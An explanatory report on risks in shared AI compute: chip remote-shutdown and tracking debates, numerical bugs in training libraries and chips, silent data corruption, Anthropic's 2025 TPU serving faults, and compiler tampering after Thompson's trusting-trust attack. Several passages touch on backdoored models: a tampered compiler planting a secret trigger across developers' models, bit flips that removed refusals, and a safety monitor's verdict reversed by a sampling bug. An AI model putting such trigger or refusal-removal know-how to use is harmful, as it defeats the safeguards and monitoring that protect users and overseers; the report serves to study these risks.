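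Nvidia's Reber made a related argument using the example of the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have held the keys to. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while keeping the government out. The government's keys made the public distrust the chip and didn't reliably give the government access. Nvidia's own record supports Reber's argument. Its small tool for starting containers had two serious flaws in a row, so a shutdown mechanism in every chip would probably have some too.

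This argument is much weaker against location checks, which Nvidia's industry association also opposed, because a check that only reports gives nobody control over the chip. Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, so customers can at least examine the published code. Remote shutdown adds little when the owner cooperates, because the owner can already cut the power. It matters mainly when the owner refuses. A government may then prefer to send police or inspectors, because a stolen key can't make them all fail at once. It may be unable to send either abroad, and that is the strongest argument for putting the control in the chip.

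Coercion is harder to prevent by design than theft. Even with perfect security, a US government that held the keys to a shutdown feature could threaten any country that ran its hospitals or banks on American chips. Requiring signatures from several governments would reduce that danger, but it would also slow a shutdown in an emergency. Without some such arrangement, other countries have a reason to buy chips that lack the feature, and each one that does also puts its computing beyond the reach of the checks. The H20 dispute gave China such a reason before Nvidia had agreed to any tracking.

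## Numerical errors in shared training code and chips

An arithmetic error during training can spoil a model without an attacker, whereas a flaw in a driver usually does serious harm only if somebody exploits it. The error is also hard to notice because a slightly wrong number looks much like a right one.

### How computers round numbers

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between the exponent and the fraction, which holds the digits. More exponent bits allow larger and smaller numbers, and more fraction bits leave smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. AI developers prefer short formats because halving the number of bits halves the memory each number takes up and can double a chip's speed.

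| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |

BF16 (bfloat16), the usual number format for training large models, cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, since each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first and then the 1 gives 1.0078, although the exact answer is 1.006. Kernels add numbers in different orders, so two correct kernels can give slightly different results.

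These rounding errors are mostly harmless because about as many are upward as downward, so they largely cancel out. Developers also limit the harm by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32. Problems arise when the errors are all in the same direction, or when the code accurately calculates the wrong quantity.

### A wrong average in fine-tuning code

A GPU often has too little memory to process a whole batch of training text at once, so the training code splits the batch into smaller ones, adds up their gradients and changes the weights once at the end. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Several widely used libraries got it wrong by averaging the loss (a measure of prediction error) within each small batch and then averaging those averages.

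Suppose one small batch contains a single token (a word or word fragment) with a loss of 4, and another contains three tokens with a loss of 1 each. The average over all four tokens is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75, but the average of the two batch averages is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. In the second calculation, the single token gets half of the weight instead of a quarter, and the other three get a sixth each.

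*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) reports that the error was first noticed in 2021 and that Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. The Hans' company, Unsloth, released a fix on 15 October and helped Hugging Face correct its training code within days. The error had therefore survived for about three years after it was first noticed. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now describes dividing by the number of tokens the model has to predict.

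Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Its code normally packs texts together so that every small batch has the same number of tokens, and then the two averages agree, as Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) explain in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. Frontier pretraining runs therefore probably avoided the error, and the Hans were too broad in saying that it harmed everyone's training, including pretraining. Programmers carried the pretraining code over to fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers of different lengths, and there it computed the wrong average at almost every step. The faulty loss can be too low as well as too high. If the lone token had a loss of 1 and the other three had 4 each, the faulty method would give 2.5 instead of 3.25. The Hans argued that the faulty loss is always too high, but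 their proof assumes that every text has the same total loss.

The error did affect the Allen Institute for AI, which was fine-tuning open models called Tülu 3. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the silent error came to light when models trained with the institute's own framework scored worse than models trained in other settings, such as on TPUs, and the wrong average turned out to be the main reason for the gap.

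According to Limozin and colleagues, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had the mistake in April 2026, but verl, a reinforcement learning library, had fixed it by then.

### Missing gradients in DeepSpeed

Limozin and colleagues also found a more damaging error in Microsoft's DeepSpeed. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can do part of each weight update in the computer's main memory. After a change in September 2024, only the gradients from the first small batch of each step reached main memory when this option was used. With eight small batches per step, seven-eighths of the data had no effect on the weights. The error lasted about a year and a half, until the researchers submitted a correction, and it affected at least three other libraries built on DeepSpeed.

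The researchers measured the effect of both errors by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The model averaged 48.3 percent on six tests with both errors present, 49.1 percent with only the wrong average fixed, 53.4 percent with only the missing gradients fixed, and 54.0 percent with both fixed. The same training in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, gave 53.8 percent.

Several research groups had meanwhile reported that their new training methods were better than ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They reached the same wrong conclusion because they had all run the fine-tuning for the comparison on the same faulty libraries. With the fine-tuning done correctly, the ordinary method beat all five new methods on mathematics.

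Limozin and colleagues warn that the errors may have invalidated results in other areas too. Safety research is an obvious candidate. A study might test whether a new method makes models more honest than ordinary fine-tuning does. If a bug had weakened the ordinary fine-tuning, the study would exaggerate the new method's benefit. Other groups using the same library might then appear to confirm the result.

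### The same rounding mistake in rival frameworks

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), by Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen of Google DeepMind, describes two mistakes in the standard code of JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Changing frameworks helped with the missing gradients, but it would not have helped here because all three frameworks have these mistakes.

Softmax turns a model's raw scores for each possible next token into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. To keep the numbers from growing too large, the frameworks first subtract the highest score, so the top token contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total. If the top token's score is far above the rest, all the other tokens together contribute only a tiny amount, e⁻ᵐ, where m measures how far ahead the top token is. Once m passes about 16.6 in FP32, or 5.5 in BF16, 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds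 to exactly 1.

The gradients on all the tokens' scores should add up to zero. When the right token's probability rounds to 1, its gradient becomes zero, while those for the wrong tokens stay slightly positive. In small networks learning arithmetic, this caused sudden jumps in the loss. One network's accuracy on new problems fell from 61 to 23 percent after such a jump, while a network with corrected code climbed steadily to 85 percent.

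Large language models are probably much less vulnerable. The jumps happen when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one answer for every example in a batch, and on ordinary text a language model spreads the probability across several options for many of the next tokens.

The other mistake occurs when a developer trains one model to match another, or penalises a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The frameworks calculate the two models' probabilities separately and subtract one from the other. This can leave a small gradient even when the probabilities are identical. In one example from Barron and colleagues, the standard code gave one of three gradients the wrong sign, though all three were smaller than a ten-millionth.

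Some of Knight and Leveson's students shared a rounding mistake of this kind. JAX and PyTorch are separate programs, but a developer who switched from one to the other would have kept both errors.

### The FlashAttention failure

Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens that came before, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted sum of lists of numbers called values. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, does this in blocks so that the chip never has to store the full table of scores.

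For more than two years, people training small GPT-2 models with FlashAttention in BF16 reported that the loss exploded after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, found the cause by replaying a failed run with exactly the same data and changing one part of the calculation at a time. Computing attention all at once instead of in blocks didn't help, but either using standard attention in the model's second layer or calculating the attention output in FP32 did.

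The error starts when several tokens tie for the highest score. Each then gets a weight of exactly 1 before the final division, so its values enter the sum unchanged. In the part of the model that failed, many of these values were negative. Adding two negative BF16 numbers often produces one digit too many for the format, and rounding the sum to fit tended to make it too negative. In one example, the exact sum was about −4.704 but BF16 stored −4.71875.

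Errors like this would normally cancel out over many tokens, but these all changed the gradient in a similar way. They pushed the same weights in the same direction step after step until training collapsed.

The fix is a small change to softmax. When scores tie for the highest, the corrected kernel subtracts a larger number from every score, so all the weights are below 1. In exact arithmetic, the final division would cancel this change. With the corrected kernel, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion.

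Qiu and Yao report consistent findings on two Nvidia GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910B. Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips would not have avoided this failure, because the fault came from the number format and the algorithm, which both companies' chips can use. But they tested only GPT-2 models, and many newer models normalise their attention scores in a way that probably stops the errors from building up. An exploding loss is also easy to notice, so the failure mainly wasted time.

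### Low-precision sums on Nvidia's Hopper chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly in FP8 on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for China. Both GPUs belong to the Hopper generation. DeepSeek found that the H800s added FP8 products less precisely than it needed. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding, while FP32 keeps 24.

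A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, so small additions can be lost when the running total is large. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports that the chip keeps 13 fraction bits and cuts off the rest. At that precision, the next number it can represent after 4,096 is 4,096.5, so adding 0.4 to 4,096 a thousand times, one at a time, would leave the total at 4,096 instead of 4,496. In DeepSeek's test, with sums of 4,096 random products, the largest error was nearly 2 percent.

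DeepSeek's engineers solved this in software. After every 128 products, their kernel moves the partial sum to another part of the chip, which adds it to the total in FP32. In trials on two smaller models, the loss with FP8 training stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with BF16.

Every Hopper GPU has this limit, and a few FP8 libraries still used the imprecise sums by default when DeepSeek published its report. The limit comes from Nvidia's design rather than from FP8. Intel's Gaudi chips add FP8 products in FP32, at least when each matrix has a single scaling factor, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025). A developer could therefore have avoided this problem by changing chips, which would not have prevented the FlashAttention failure. DeepSeek published its workaround, but few American laboratories disclose enough about their training to show whether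 they had the same problem.

### Different arithmetic in training and in use

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference server, such as vLLM or SGLang, and calculate the gradients with separate training software. Both use the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for each token.

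*Relax* (2026) measured this for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with SGLang generating the answers and Megatron training the model. In BF16, the two programs' log probabilities for each token differed by 0.0122. Over a 1,000-token answer, random differences of this size would typically add up to about 0.4, so the programs' probabilities for the whole answer would differ by a factor of about 1.5. If the differences all had the same sign, the factor would be nearly 200,000.

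*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes two problems to the mismatch. First, the gradients are biased because they are computed as if the training software had generated the answers, and this bias can make training unstable or even collapse. Second, the finished weights are optimized for the training software, but users get their answers from the inference server.

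Their remedy was to go back to FP16, an older format with eight times the precision of BF16 but a much smaller range. Very small gradients can round to zero in FP16, so the training code multiplies the loss by a large number and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. Training became more stable and reached higher rewards across several models, algorithms and frameworks. *Relax* reports a smaller benefit. FP16 cut the mismatch to 0.0016 and the model reached a positive reward in half as many steps, but the final reward was about the same.

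The choice of format mattered much less once training was over. Qi and colleagues ran a finished model in three formats on a mathematics test, and it scored 22.6 percent in BF16, 20.1 in FP16 and 22.3 in FP32. A company that tests a model's safety on one inference server and releases it on another is therefore probably testing nearly the same model it releases. But a compiler bug can make the difference larger, as happened when Anthropic served Claude on TPUs in 2025.

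### Silent data corruption

A chip that has a tiny manufacturing defect or has worn with age can also give wrong results without raising an error. The defect may show only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so the chip can pass its factory tests and fail months later.

When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. That was 1.4 percent of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures include only errors that somebody noticed, so the true numbers were probably higher.

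In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence of what such errors do to a model. A cloud company lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent errors. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with software that made any two healthy machines give exactly the same results. Any difference therefore came from the faulty hardware.

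Individual results were sometimes wrong by a factor of hundreds or more, but such errors were rare on most of the machines. The total error in a step's gradient was at most 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the weights on the faulty machines slowly drifted away from those on the healthy one, but the loss stayed almost identical, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have noticed a problem.

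The researchers then fine-tuned a finished model on question-answering tests. Most of the results from the faulty machines were about as good as those from the healthy one. On one test, the faulty machines changed up to 6.2 percent of the answers, while shuffling the data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7 percent. The exception was a faulty machine where the loss jumped near the end of the run, and the resulting model got every question wrong. In a real training run, a faulty machine would contribute only a small part of each gradient, but an infinite or undefined number from it could still spread to every copy of the model.

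Studies from 2026 mostly create the faults on purpose. The largest, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, used three million hours of simulator time to study the circuits of a data-centre GPU. It found that a fault often changes several bits at once and tends to affect neighbouring calculations together. These findings let researchers imitate faults more realistically, but the study did not involve training a frontier model.

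In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) added faults to the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused jumps in the loss or lasting changes in the weights. Repeating the most recent step whenever an update looked suspicious prevented most of the harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults did the most lasting damage in the calculations behind attention scores. Protecting the most vulnerable calculations slowed training by 2 to 7 percent.

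### Random faults and design faults

A defect in one of Meta's chips is almost no help in predicting whether Google's chips will go wrong that week. Even if both companies bought from the same bad production run, their errors would occur at different moments and change different weights. So β for random faults is close to zero in the beta-factor model.

A fault in a chip's design is present in every chip made from it. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a lookup table on the chip lacked a few entries. Every Pentium of that design made the same errors, so repeating a division on a second one would not have revealed the mistake.

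The two kinds of fault therefore need different checks. Repeating a step on another chip of the same model catches a random fault, and Ma and colleagues recommend keeping some spare machines running this check. Repeating the step would not catch Hopper's imprecise sums or the wrong average in Hugging Face's code, because the second run would make the same error. Those faults show up only when somebody compares different chips or different software, as the Tülu team did. The FlashAttention failure required a comparison with another algorithm or number format, because changing the chip was not enough.

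### Whether numerical errors could make models harmful

An error that gave several companies' models the same harmful disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users, would be much worse than one that made a model slow or weaker. Rounding errors and faulty chips are unlikely to create such a disposition. To create one, training has to push a model in a consistent direction across many examples, based on what the text means, and a faulty chip's errors don't depend on that meaning. Researchers have removed a model's refusals by flipping bits, but they had to choose the bits carefully, and random faults would almost never hit such a combination.

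The FlashAttention failure shows that rounding can push weights consistently in one direction, but the push made the numbers grow until training broke down. Ordinary training also works against errors that make predictions worse.

This argument rests mostly on how training works, because there is little direct evidence. Ma and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, not honesty or willingness to help with crimes. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, describes their cumulative effect on a model's final behaviour as largely unexplored.

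Mistakes in the logic of training code are more worrying, because they can treat some kinds of text differently from others. Refusals, for example, are often short. Suppose one small batch contains a 20-token refusal and another a 980-token helpful answer. The refusal should get 2 percent of the weight, but the faulty average gives it 50 percent. Anyone using such a library would have trained their models to refuse more strongly than intended, and installing the fix could have weakened the refusals without anyone choosing that. It is conjecture that this noticeably changed any model's behaviour.

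Limozin and colleagues think the missing gradients in DeepSpeed left Llama-3.1-8B undertrained in earlier work. Researchers had said the model could not follow a full set of instructions at the start of a conversation, and had given it simpler ones. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full set without trouble. If the same bug had affected the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, several developers might have released models that refused less reliably.

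A coding error has given a model a harmful aim at least once. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a small model from human ratings when a mistake in their own code reversed the sign of the reward. The model stayed fluent but learned to write sexually explicit text, which the researchers had told the raters to mark lowest. The problem was obvious as soon as the researchers read the output. An error that extreme in a shared library would probably be fixed within a week.

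A smaller error could go unnoticed for much longer. If it made a model slightly too willing to hide mistakes, that would look like an ordinary disappointing result. Developers test for such behaviour before release and can train against it whatever its cause. But if they trained the model that grades those tests with the same faulty library, the grader might be too lenient about the same behaviour.

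## Claude on three kinds of chip, and other American alternatives to Nvidia

Running the same work on a different chip can expose an arithmetic error. In August 2025 Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) when users began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults. Frontier developers rarely publish this much about how they serve a model, so the postmortem is unusually good evidence of how using several kinds of chip works out in practice.

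### The three faults of August 2025

| Fault | Claude models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September; last repairs on 18 September | 0.8 percent at first, 16 percent in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | About 25 August to 4 September; to 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

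The first fault was a routing error unrelated to the chips. Some ordinary requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August a routine change to how the service spread its load sent many more there. The system usually kept each user on the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

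The wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to questions in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. On 9 September Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed it as resolved, but three days later the company found that it had also affected Opus 3.

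### How the compiler lost the likeliest token

To write the next token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The server then keeps only the most likely tokens, adding their probabilities from the highest down until the total reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of those tokens at random. This method, called top-p sampling, prevents the model from occasionally choosing nonsense.

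Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97, "located" 0.012 and "the" 0.009. These three add up to 0.991, so the server discards everything else and picks "Paris" about 98 percent of the time.

To do this, the server has to find the most likely tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over dozens of them, and sorting the whole list would mean moving a lot of data. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds roughly the k most likely tokens. A common way to do this is to divide the tokens into groups, keep the most likely token in each group and sort only those. If two likely tokens fall into the same group, the less likely one is dropped. The most likely token overall should always be kept, because it is also the most likely in its group.

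In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but XLA, Google's compiler, converted some of the steps to the more precise FP32 because TPUs process it faster. Steps that should have identified the same token as most likely were then comparing slightly different numbers, so that token could be dropped. A default setting allows this conversion, so XLA was working as designed. Anthropic added a workaround.

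On 26 August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to handle the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in XLA's approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. In the example above, the server could lose "Paris" and have to choose from tokens that together had a 3 percent chance.

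The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers were using debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact top-k operation, which was only slightly slower, and worked with Google's engineers to fix the compiler.

Bjarke Roune, who led software for an earlier TPU at Google, estimates in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that XLA has the most comprehensive tests of any machine-learning compiler.

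Anthropic's quality and safety tests missed the problems partly because Claude usually recovers from a single odd word. A model that monitors other models may be unable to recover if it gives its verdict in one word. Even if it assigned a 97 percent probability to "unsafe", losing the most likely token would reverse the verdict.

### What the three platforms did for Claude

Both TPU faults affected only Anthropic's own service, not customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. They would not have affected requests that ran on Trainium or Nvidia GPUs. If Claude had run only on TPUs, with the same software everywhere, many more requests would have been at risk.

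The mix of chips may not be the only reason some requests were unaffected. Vertex AI belongs to Google, so some requests to Claude there probably ran on TPUs as well. If so, they were unaffected because Anthropic had not made the same changes on that service. A developer with only one kind of chip can get the same protection by updating its servers in stages.

The routing fault, by contrast, reached all three services because it was in software above the chip level. It affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a later set of faults to three changes to Claude Code and related products, and found that the servers running the model were unaffected. So a second kind of chip would not have helped with four of the six faults in the two reports.

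Running three platforms also made the 2025 bugs harder to diagnose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that each bug "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". The complaints pointed to no single cause, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The first bug took effect on 5 August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month.

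Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the flexibility of using several kinds of chip justified the effect on Anthropic's speed and its customers. A Claude that ran only on Nvidia GPUs would have avoided both TPU faults, but it would have been fully exposed to any mistake in Nvidia's software. Anthropic says it uses several platforms to get enough capacity and to serve users around the world, so relying on Nvidia alone may have made the service smaller as well as simpler.

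Anthropic could also have compared the outputs of its three platforms. Given the same text, all three should nearly always give the same most likely next token, so a TPU server whose results kept differing from those of the other two platforms would have stood out. The comparison would have had to include live servers, because the bug depended on how many requests a server was handling at once. After the incident, Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on the live service.

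MPT Solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude is available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If each cloud holds its own copy of the weights, the risk of theft increases.

### How far other American developers have moved from Nvidia

Of the companies that started on Nvidia GPUs, Anthropic has gone furthest in adopting alternatives. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had trained its earlier models on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs and would train the next on Trainium. Claude now runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to TechCrunch's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that Anthropic has also committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training. They expect it to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind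 by 2029. By then, a fault in Google's chips or compiler could affect two of the leading developers at once, as a fault in CUDA could affect OpenAI and Meta today.

OpenAI has signed large deals, but many of the chips have yet to arrive. In October 2025 it announced an agreement to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD (2026) said in July that the first racks were still on schedule and that deliveries would speed up during 2027. OpenAI has also arranged to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to TechCrunch, and in October 2026 it announced plans to buy TPUs.

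OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, only runs finished models. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom and planned the first deployment for the end of 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that the company had only engineering samples and that most of the planned production would come in late 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40 percent of the chips. For the next year or so, a serious fault in Nvidia's software would therefore still affect most of OpenAI's work, and Jalapeño will not reduce that risk for training even after it is widely deployed.

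Meta buys chips from almost everyone. Its own MTIA chips mostly rank posts and advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MTIA*). Chip-industry sources told Liu (2026, *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*) that Meta's orders for its own chips could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's, but Shan and colleagues say Meta's effort has not got off the ground. For its language models, Meta relies on other companies' chips. Deutscher (2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*) reports that Meta expanded its orders for Nvidia's newest GPUs and adopted AMD's racks on the same day in October.

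Meta also uses Google's TPU chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October 2026 that they were serving AI models there in production. Faisal's (2026) *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* reported that in December Meta was close to leasing another 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years, though the terms could still change. The lease would cover about a sixteenth of the AMD capacity that OpenAI has agreed to deploy.

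### The software that moves with the developer

Moving to TPUs has often meant leaving PyTorch. JAX became the main framework for programming Google's chips, and Willison (2025) noticed that the code samples in Anthropic's postmortem use it. A developer that moved from PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs to JAX on TPUs changed its framework, compiler and chip at once.

Google has since made the move much easier. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, April 2026) describes software that lets a developer run an existing PyTorch program on a TPU by changing the device name to "tpu". PyTorch passes each operation to TorchTPU, which rewrites it in a standard form for XLA, and XLA turns that into instructions for the chip. The most demanding operations still need kernels written specially for TPUs.

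The two leading open-source inference servers, vLLM and SGLang, previously relied on JAX to use TPUs, but both now have versions that use PyTorch directly. Meta uses the SGLang version. LMSYS (2026) says SGLang already runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

This makes it easier to avoid a fault in Nvidia's driver, but a company that moves to TPUs this way is still exposed to any faults in PyTorch. The unsafe message handling in SGLang could also still affect users who switch chips, wherever both versions share the code. PyTorch users who move to TPUs also start to depend on XLA, so a bug like the one that dropped Claude's most likely token could affect developers who have never used JAX.

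The other chips also keep much of the familiar software.

| Chip | Main compilers and kernel languages | Runs PyTorch | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | CUDA, Triton, XLA | Yes | TSMC |
| AMD GPUs | ROCm, Triton, Gluon | Yes | TSMC |
| Google TPUs | XLA, Pallas | Yes | TSMC |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | Yes | TSMC |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Gluon | Not stated; OpenAI has its own inference server | TSMC |

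AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises that PyTorch users can work as usual on its newest Trainium chips. AMD and OpenAI work together on Triton and on Gluon, a language built on Triton that gives programmers closer control of the chip. They also work together on LLVM, the toolkit that underlies both AMD's and Nvidia's compilers.

LLVM has many undiscovered bugs. Justin Lebar, who has worked on AI compilers at Google and OpenAI, spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that searched its code for them. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) reports hundreds of plausible bugs, many of which could make LLVM translate a correct program into a wrong one. Few are likely to affect AI kernels, and some may not be real bugs. But a bug in the parts of LLVM that both compilers share could undo the protection a company hoped to gain by adding AMD's chips.

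### The same factories and memory makers

TSMC makes every chip in the table. According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño uses the same version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process as Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* also names TSMC as the manufacturer. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, which has its own factories. It is unclear whether Samsung will take over any of TSMC's work for OpenAI.

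High-bandwidth memory is almost as concentrated, with three main makers. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the same generation of memory as the newest GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and Shan and colleagues think one of the three, Samsung, is the likely supplier.

If an earthquake or a war closed TSMC's factories, a developer with contracts for all five kinds of chip would therefore be little better off than one that bought only from Nvidia. In the beta-factor model, β for such a shortage is close to 1. But the immediate harm would be economic, because models already running would not stop. A hidden weakness in the manufacturing process is less likely to affect every chip in the same way, because each design arranges its circuits differently.

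As developers move away from Nvidia, a location check built only into Nvidia's products covers less of the world's computing power. Inspectors enforcing a limit on dangerous training runs could instead count chips as they leave TSMC, which makes nearly all of the leading ones, whoever designs them.

### Kernels written by AI

The biggest obstacle to leaving Nvidia has long been rewriting and tuning kernels for another chip. Coding models now do much of that work, and the best public evidence of this comes from Jalapeño.

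OpenAI's engineers had no existing software for the new chip. They wrote its kernels at a very low level, and some were about 3,000 lines long. People were closely involved at first, but later the engineers used a more automated version of Codex, the company's coding agent. When Shan and colleagues asked to test a DeepSeek model, OpenAI had no kernels for the kind of attention that model uses. Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. In less than two weeks, the chip's output more than doubled in some settings.

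OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing off Codex, supplied the test's figures, though Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its laboratory. The test did not use the largest open models or include the long, many-step conversations typical of agents. Even so, getting several large models to run well on a new chip within three months of receiving it is impressive, and it suggests that CUDA no longer protects Nvidia as well as it did.

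Other chips still need more human work. AMD says Codex is already good at writing Triton code and is improving at Gluon, but that experts still spend substantial effort adapting new models to its hardware. Ibarra and colleagues report that tuning the first model for TorchTPU took hundreds of engineering hours. For a frontier developer, that labor costs almost nothing compared with the chips. The larger expense is probably in training and in checking that everything works on thousands of chips at once, but neither article measures it.

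AI may also make chips cheaper to design. OpenAI says its models helped take Jalapeño from first design to a version ready for the factory in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team, which is still very fast.

If this continues, more developers will be able to keep a second kind of chip ready, and they may need shared compilers less. But one coding model could repeat its mistakes on every chip. OpenAI checks each kernel's results, and Shan and colleagues also found that models running on Jalapeño scored about as well as on Nvidia GPUs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Similar scores are weak evidence that the kernels are right, since Anthropic's own tests missed a fault that sometimes threw away Claude's best answer.

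## Tampering hidden in compilers and build tools

The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 was an accident, and users noticed it because it spoiled ordinary answers. Someone who tampered with a compiler could leave ordinary answers unchanged and alter only those that follow a secret trigger. If several developers used that compiler, the same trigger could work on all their models.

### Thompson's compiler

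*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Ken Thompson, 1984) explains why reading a compiler's source code is not enough to rule out tampering. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into an executable, the file that the machine runs. The compiler is also a program, and its makers usually build each new version by compiling its source code with the previous version's executable.

Thompson altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a backdoor that accepted either the user's password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson made a second alteration that caused the compiler to insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson compiled the altered source, installed the resulting executable, and then deleted both alterations from the source. The source code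 of both programs now showed no trace of the attack, but any compiler built with that executable still added the backdoor to the login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to use untrusted code. The same kind of tampering would work in an assembler or a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original backdoor code from Thompson and ran it. The code was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Thompson had got another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler in about 1975. A bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the self-copying without learning what they had broken, and the backdoor spread no further.

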